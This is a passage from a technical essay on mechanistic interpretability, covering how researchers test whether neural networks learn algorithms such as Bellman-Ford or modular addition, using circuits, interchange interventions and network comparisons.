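If the total is within ε of its minimum, and 0 < ε < η < 1/(2MP), then on any graph, every distance the network calculates is within a fraction Mε of the correct distance after K rounds.

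P is the smallest number of non-zero parameters that can carry out K rounds of Bellman-Ford in such a network. The first step of the proof is that a network with fewer must make a large error on one of the training graphs. A network with more has a penalty of at least η for each extra parameter, which puts it more than ε above the minimum. Any network that meets the condition therefore has exactly P non-zero parameters.

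With so few parameters, the network reduces to K simple updates that each scale the edge weights, take a minimum and scale the result. The training paths then fix the scaling factors closely enough that the network must implement Bellman-Ford. The upper limit on η keeps the penalty weak enough that a smaller but wrong network can't have a lower total loss. Removing all P parameters would lower the penalty by less than 1/(2M), the amount that an error of one half at a single node adds to the average error.

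In a network with L = K = m = 2, P is 10. Since ε is below 1/(2MP), the guaranteed error Mε is below 1/(2P), or 5%, however many training nodes there are.

The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach this minimum. Gradient descent cannot directly reduce a count of non-zero parameters, so the researchers penalised the sum of the parameters' absolute values instead. They trained a two-layer network on two rounds of Bellman-Ford and tested it on random graphs with 100 to 1,000 nodes. The average relative error was about 0.4% with the penalty and 2% without it. When they applied the network three times in a row to carry out six rounds, the error stayed at 0.2% to 0.4% with the penalty but rose to 6% to 10% without it.

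These networks also have the minimum operation built in, along with the rule that each node receives information only from its neighbours. Training therefore has to find the right parameter values for a structure that already resembles Bellman-Ford. The training graphs include partly completed searches, and the targets include correct distances instead of just pointers.

LinearPGN, the network that Mirjanić and colleagues compared with the faulty variants, met few of these conditions. It trained on random graphs with no penalty on its parameters. It gave its answers as pointers, which can be wrong at a near tie even if every distance is within 1% of the truth. For a network like this, a perfect score on eight paths, or even eight thousand, would not rule out an error on another graph.

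## Can a network give the right answers by another algorithm, and do internal tests find out?

A network can get a perfect score on a large test without following the algorithm its trainers had in mind. *MINAR* describes a graph network trained on graphs with at most six nodes to decide which nodes a breadth-first search would reach. It scored 100% on a test with graphs of up to 200 nodes. The network was also learning to calculate shortest-path distances, and it called a node reachable if the node's distance was small enough, rather than carrying out a breadth-first search.

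### A distance limit instead of a search

The network calculated distances with two rounds of Bellman-Ford, in the set-up that Nerem and colleagues used for their theorems. Its input gave the source a distance of 0 and every other node 1,000, which stood for infinity. A separate input marked the source with a 1 and the other nodes with a 0. A real breadth-first search would pass this mark from node to node and ignore edge lengths.

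To find out how the network reached its answers, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that reproduces the behavior without the rest of the network. Removing each of the 18,432 connections in turn would have taken thousands of runs, so they estimated the effects instead. They ran the network on each graph and on a corrupted copy, in which every edge had length 0 and the starting marks were reversed. For each connection, they multiplied the difference between its values in the two runs by the output's sensitivity to the receiving neuron. They measured this sensitivity at 20 points between the corrupted input and the original, then averaged the results over nodes and graphs. They built the circuit from the highest-scoring connections, adding a complete path from input to output for each.

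The circuit had only 11 connections:

| Part of the network | Reachability accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full network | 100% |
| Circuit alone | 98.3% |
| Everything except the circuit | 82.0% |

About 82% of the test nodes were reachable, so without the circuit the network did no better than a program that always answers "reachable". The circuit alone recovered about 91% of the full network's advantage over that program. The rest must depend on connections outside the circuit.

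The circuit was almost identical to the one for shortest paths. Its reachability score was

score = −0.2927 × h + 2.6463

where h is an internal value that represents the node's distance. A positive score means "reachable", so the answer changes at h = 2.6463 / 0.2927, or about 9.04. Nodes that the search has not reached still have a distance near 1,000, far above this limit. The formula therefore predicts that the network will fail on nodes that are reachable but distant.

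The distance beyond which the network wrongly calls a node unreachable depends on the scale of h. If h equals the distance, the limit is about 9, so the network gives a node at the end of two edges of length 5 a score of −0.28 and calls it unreachable. If h is half the distance, the limit is about 18. Networks often rescale the values they store, so the limit of 9.04 on h can't be read as a distance until someone has measured the scale.

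One could easily test the prediction by multiplying all the edge lengths in a graph by the same number. The correct answers would stay the same, but a large enough number should push reachable nodes past the limit. The original test graphs must have had very few reachable nodes past the limit, because the network made almost no errors on them. Before seeing the circuit, nobody had a reason to compare the network with a candidate that has a distance limit.

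The researchers also trained a network on shortest paths alone. Its circuit had 10 connections, the minimum in Nerem and colleagues' theorem. Four more training runs gave circuits that worked the same way but used different neurons. The network did well on the test graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, when its circuit still had 73 connections. The circuit shrank to 31 connections after 2,000 passes and to 10 by 3,000, so it kept changing long after the network's answers had become accurate.

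### Clock and pizza

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add numbers that wrap around at 59. Many of the networks arranged the numbers in a circle, and the researchers described two ways of adding them.

The clock algorithm adds the two angles. The pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two positions and works out which line through the centre it lies on. On a 12-hour clock with a radius of 1, the two methods work like this:

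| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Clock: total angle | Pizza: angle of midpoint | Midpoint's distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 0° and 30° | 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 300° and 90° | 390°, same as 30° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 4 + 9 = 1 | 120° and 270° | 390°, same as 30° | 195° | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 30° and 210° | 240° | None | 0 |

The first three midpoints lie on the same line, since 15° and 195° point in opposite directions. Doubling either angle gives 30°, the position of 1. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre.

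With 59 numbers on a circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are. The pizza network compensated for these near-opposite pairs by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. It reached 91.4% with three circles and 100% with six.

A clock network and a pizza network can both be right every time, so their final answers do not distinguish them. Their scores for the possible answers can. If w is the angle between 0 and 1, the two algorithms give an answer c the scores

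clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The pizza score has an extra factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues measured how much this distance affected the correct answer's score, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher numbers mean less effect. The pizza network got 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. When they isolated one of the pizza network's main circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula explained 75%.

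They also compared the effects of slightly moving each number's position. In the pizza algorithm only the midpoint matters, so moving either number has the same effect. The clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two positions, so the effect of moving one depends on where the other is. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network.

The two networks differed in their attention layers. The clock network could learn how much attention to give each number, while the pizza network always gave both numbers equal attention. Networks between these two extremes sometimes seemed to combine the algorithms. Many networks fitted neither description, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers had clearly circular arrangements.

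Later researchers questioned whether clock and pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examined networks of both kinds, including the original pizza network, and interpreted them as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the pizza network, one group of neurons favored answers spaced about four apart, and other groups with different spacings narrowed down the choice.

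Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, also analysed the two released networks. If the clock network had added the angles in its attention layer, the results should have formed a ring, but they filled a disc, as in the pizza network. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in both networks. The researchers concluded that the networks use the same algorithm.

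This disagreement is partly factual, because a disc is evidence against the original account of the clock network. But Zhong and colleagues' measurements do show a difference between the two networks. Whether the networks therefore use different algorithms depends on how much detail the description of an algorithm should include, which is also what distinguishes weak from strong equivalence.

### Identical outputs, different internals

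Clock and pizza networks give different scores even when their answers match. In a more extreme case, two systems match in every output a tester can observe. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, built two small systems like this from noisy on-off units, one in which the units feed back into each other and one in which the signal passes along a chain in one direction.

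A tester sets the input and reads the output two steps later. For every input, the two systems have the same probability of each output, so no number of these trials can distinguish them. If the tester records one unit inside the system, the odds in favor of the true system reach 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. With recordings of all four units, this takes about four trials.

He and colleagues proved that, for every such system with feedback and any chosen delay, there is a one-way system that gives the same output at that delay. The match holds only at that delay, so reading the output at another time might tell the systems apart without any internal recording. This match is weaker than the one between insertion sort and bubble sort, which return the same list however long the tester waits.

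### Copying a value from one run into another

Early decoding and similar methods read a network's internal values but cannot show that the network uses them. An interchange intervention tests this directly by copying an internal value from one run into another.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose the hypothesis is that it first adds x and y, stores the result at a particular location and then adds z. The test has four steps:

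1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), the base input. The output is 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6), the source input, and record the value at the chosen location. If the hypothesis is right, this value represents 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the value at that location with the recorded one.
4. Compare the new output with the prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

If the output is still 6, the network did not use that location. If it is 12, the hypothesis has passed one test. But this source input happens to be a poor choice for separating the possible orders of addition, because each of its numbers is 3 more than the corresponding base number. If the location held y + z, the output would be 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. The source input (2, 4, 7) works better:

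| What the location holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Interventions therefore also need inputs on which the competing hypotheses predict different outputs. For two triples of random numbers from 1 to 10, the x + y and y + z hypotheses predict the same output only 6.7% of the time, so random pairs separate them well. In tasks with yes-or-no answers, competing hypotheses agree by chance much more often.

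Some hypotheses pass the same tests whatever inputs the tester chooses. For example, a location that held x and y side by side, without adding them, would also give 9 in the second column. The tester could distinguish this case from a stored sum by looking for a part of the location that carries x alone.

The same method could distinguish the faulty variants of Bellman-Ford. In an earlier example, node v can be reached through u1, along an edge of length 0.30, or through u2, which is 0.25 from the source and has an edge of length 0.62 to v. A researcher could keep this graph fixed and replace u1's vector with vectors copied from other graphs, where u1 is nearer to the source or farther away. Correct Bellman-Ford switches from u1 to u2 when u1's copied distance rises above 0.57, the point at which both routes have length 0.87. Decay-Ford with c = 0.9 switches at about 0.61, and Greedy-Ford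 never switches. Whether and where the network switches would identify the variant without a search for rare graphs, provided that the vectors carry the distance and little else that affects the choice.

### Another agreement score

Researchers usually run many interchange interventions and report the share in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this share, called interchange intervention accuracy, to measure how closely an algorithm describes a network. This accuracy is also an agreement score, averaged over whichever pairs of inputs the researchers chose, and it has many of the same weaknesses as the score computed without interventions.

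Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the test on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that they had trained to add three numbers, x, y and z, perfectly. Up to layer 4, they could find the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could find only the complete sum. In between, each partial sum passed some of the tests and failed others. The best match was x + y, probably because the model reads from left to right and has not seen z when it processes y.

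The hypothesis that the model adds all three numbers in one step passed every test at every layer, but it includes no intermediate steps to test. Replacing everything that affects the answer with its value from the source input always produces the source input's answer, whichever algorithm the network runs. A high score is therefore strong evidence for a hypothesis only if the hypothesis could easily have failed.

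Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the model is in different states for different inputs, and they combine several simple algorithms, each covering some of the inputs. The combined description becomes less accurate as they try to explain more inputs with a specific algorithm. An average over all inputs would hide this variation between inputs.

The choice of cut-off also matters. He and colleagues looked for the smallest set of attention heads (the parts of an attention layer that work in parallel) that carries the answer to a simple language task. For example, after a sentence in which Kristi gives something to Juana, the model has to name Juana. They counted a set as sufficient if replacing its outputs with those from another sentence changed the answer as predicted more than 90% of the time.

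They tested ten copies of the language model Pythia-160m, which differed only in their random seeds. All were between 91% and 99% accurate on the task. The smallest sufficient set had one head in two copies, two heads in four and three heads in three. In the tenth, the smallest set they found had five. Accuracy alone would not have revealed these differences. However, the copies do not necessarily follow four different algorithms, because the same procedure could be spread over more heads, and a set that succeeds 89% of the time does not count as sufficient.

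Small samples make such results unreliable. He et al. tested the common practice of estimating success rates from a batch of prompts and reporting whether any set passes the cut-off. When the best set was actually half a percentage point below the cut-off, this practice produced a false pass 38% of the time with 100 prompts and still did so 16% of the time with 2,000. A stricter rule, under which data collection continued until the evidence for a pass reached 20 to 1, produced no false passes in 3,600 trials. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven parts of the analysis and found that evidence about circuits did not hold up under reasonable changes in method.

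### Many explanations for one network

Even perfect scores may not single out one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match their intermediate steps to groups of neurons with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. When they started from circuits instead, they found 85 that reproduced XOR without error, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations.

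This ambiguity grew with the size of the network. The median number of circuit interpretations was 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise. With so few inputs, many hypotheses can make the same predictions and pass every test. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. This suggests the problem is not limited to the smallest networks, though telling zeros from ones is still a simple task.

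It is also unclear how much uniqueness matters. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who wants to predict or control a network's behavior may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so reliably. But when two incompatible explanations both score perfectly, the scores do not show which algorithm the network has learned. Choosing the simplest explanation did not settle that question in their experiments.

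### When the map does the work

A network rarely keeps x + y in a single neuron, so researchers must first translate its internal values into the algorithm's variables. They usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which mix the values in fixed proportions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

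They proved that almost any algorithm for a task then matches almost any network that solves it, with perfect interchange accuracy. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
- No two inputs produce the same internal state at any layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
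- The network solves the task.

The three-number sum shows why. If every input leaves a different internal state, a flexible enough map can recognise the state for (1, 2, 3) and label it either "x + y = 3" or "y + z = 5". After the test swaps a value, the map can translate the result back into any state that gives the predicted output, so the map carries out the algorithm and the network only has to keep the inputs distinct.

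The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, not that researchers could learn it from limited data. But Sutter and colleagues did learn such maps for untrained language models, which had random weights and could not do the task of naming who receives something. Interchange accuracy on new sentences was close to 100%. In a small untrained network for comparing pairs of inputs, it was over 80%.

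Linear maps gave more sensible results. In the largest language model tested, they came close to a perfect score only after training, when the model had also learned the task. But a linear map will miss a variable that the network stores in a non-linear way, so a low score doesn't prove that the algorithm is absent. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because nobody has a principled way to decide how flexible the map should be.

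An untrained network is a useful control. If a map fits it as well as it fits the trained network, the score is evidence of the map's flexibility, not of what the network learned in training. This control does not catch every error. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that even linear maps can combine unrelated internal features into an imitation of the variable researchers are looking for. With a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding an imitation does not rule out that the real variable exists elsewhere in the network.

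### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

All these tests need a candidate algorithm, but *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a method for deciding whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying it. The method is based on the idea that two algorithms are the same if every network that implements one also implements the other.

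The researchers first make variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect its behavior on the task, so each variant should still follow the same algorithm. They then compare internal representations by measuring how well a linear map can turn one network's into another's. If two networks share an algorithm, the first should be closer to its own variant than to the second network only about half the time. If they use different algorithms, its own variant should nearly always be closer.

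With n rounds and two comparisons in each, let s be the number of times a network's own variant was closer. The score, called congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

For example, 100 rounds give 200 comparisons. Congruity is 1 if a network's own variant is closer in 100 of them, 0.4 if it is closer in 160, and 0 if it is closer in all 200.

Sun and Toneva first tried the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

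They then compared language models on naming who receives something. Earlier researchers had found by hand that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which fits those findings. But the families also differ in training data and architecture, so their representations might differ even if their algorithm were the same. The experiment with known algorithms is better evidence, because the networks that shared an algorithm had different architectures and weights.

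The method still depends on knowing which parts of a network can change without affecting the algorithm. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took this information from the published circuits, but a network may have many valid circuits. The comparison also assumes that a linear map is the right way to judge similarity.

A match with a network built by hand could identify a trained network's algorithm, though a match with another trained network does not. Saldyt and Kambhampati set a network's weights to run Bellman-Ford exactly, and researchers could do the same for Greedy-Ford, Decay-Ford and a version that caps distances. They could then compare the trained network's internal representations with those of each candidate, as Mirjanić and colleagues did with final pointers.
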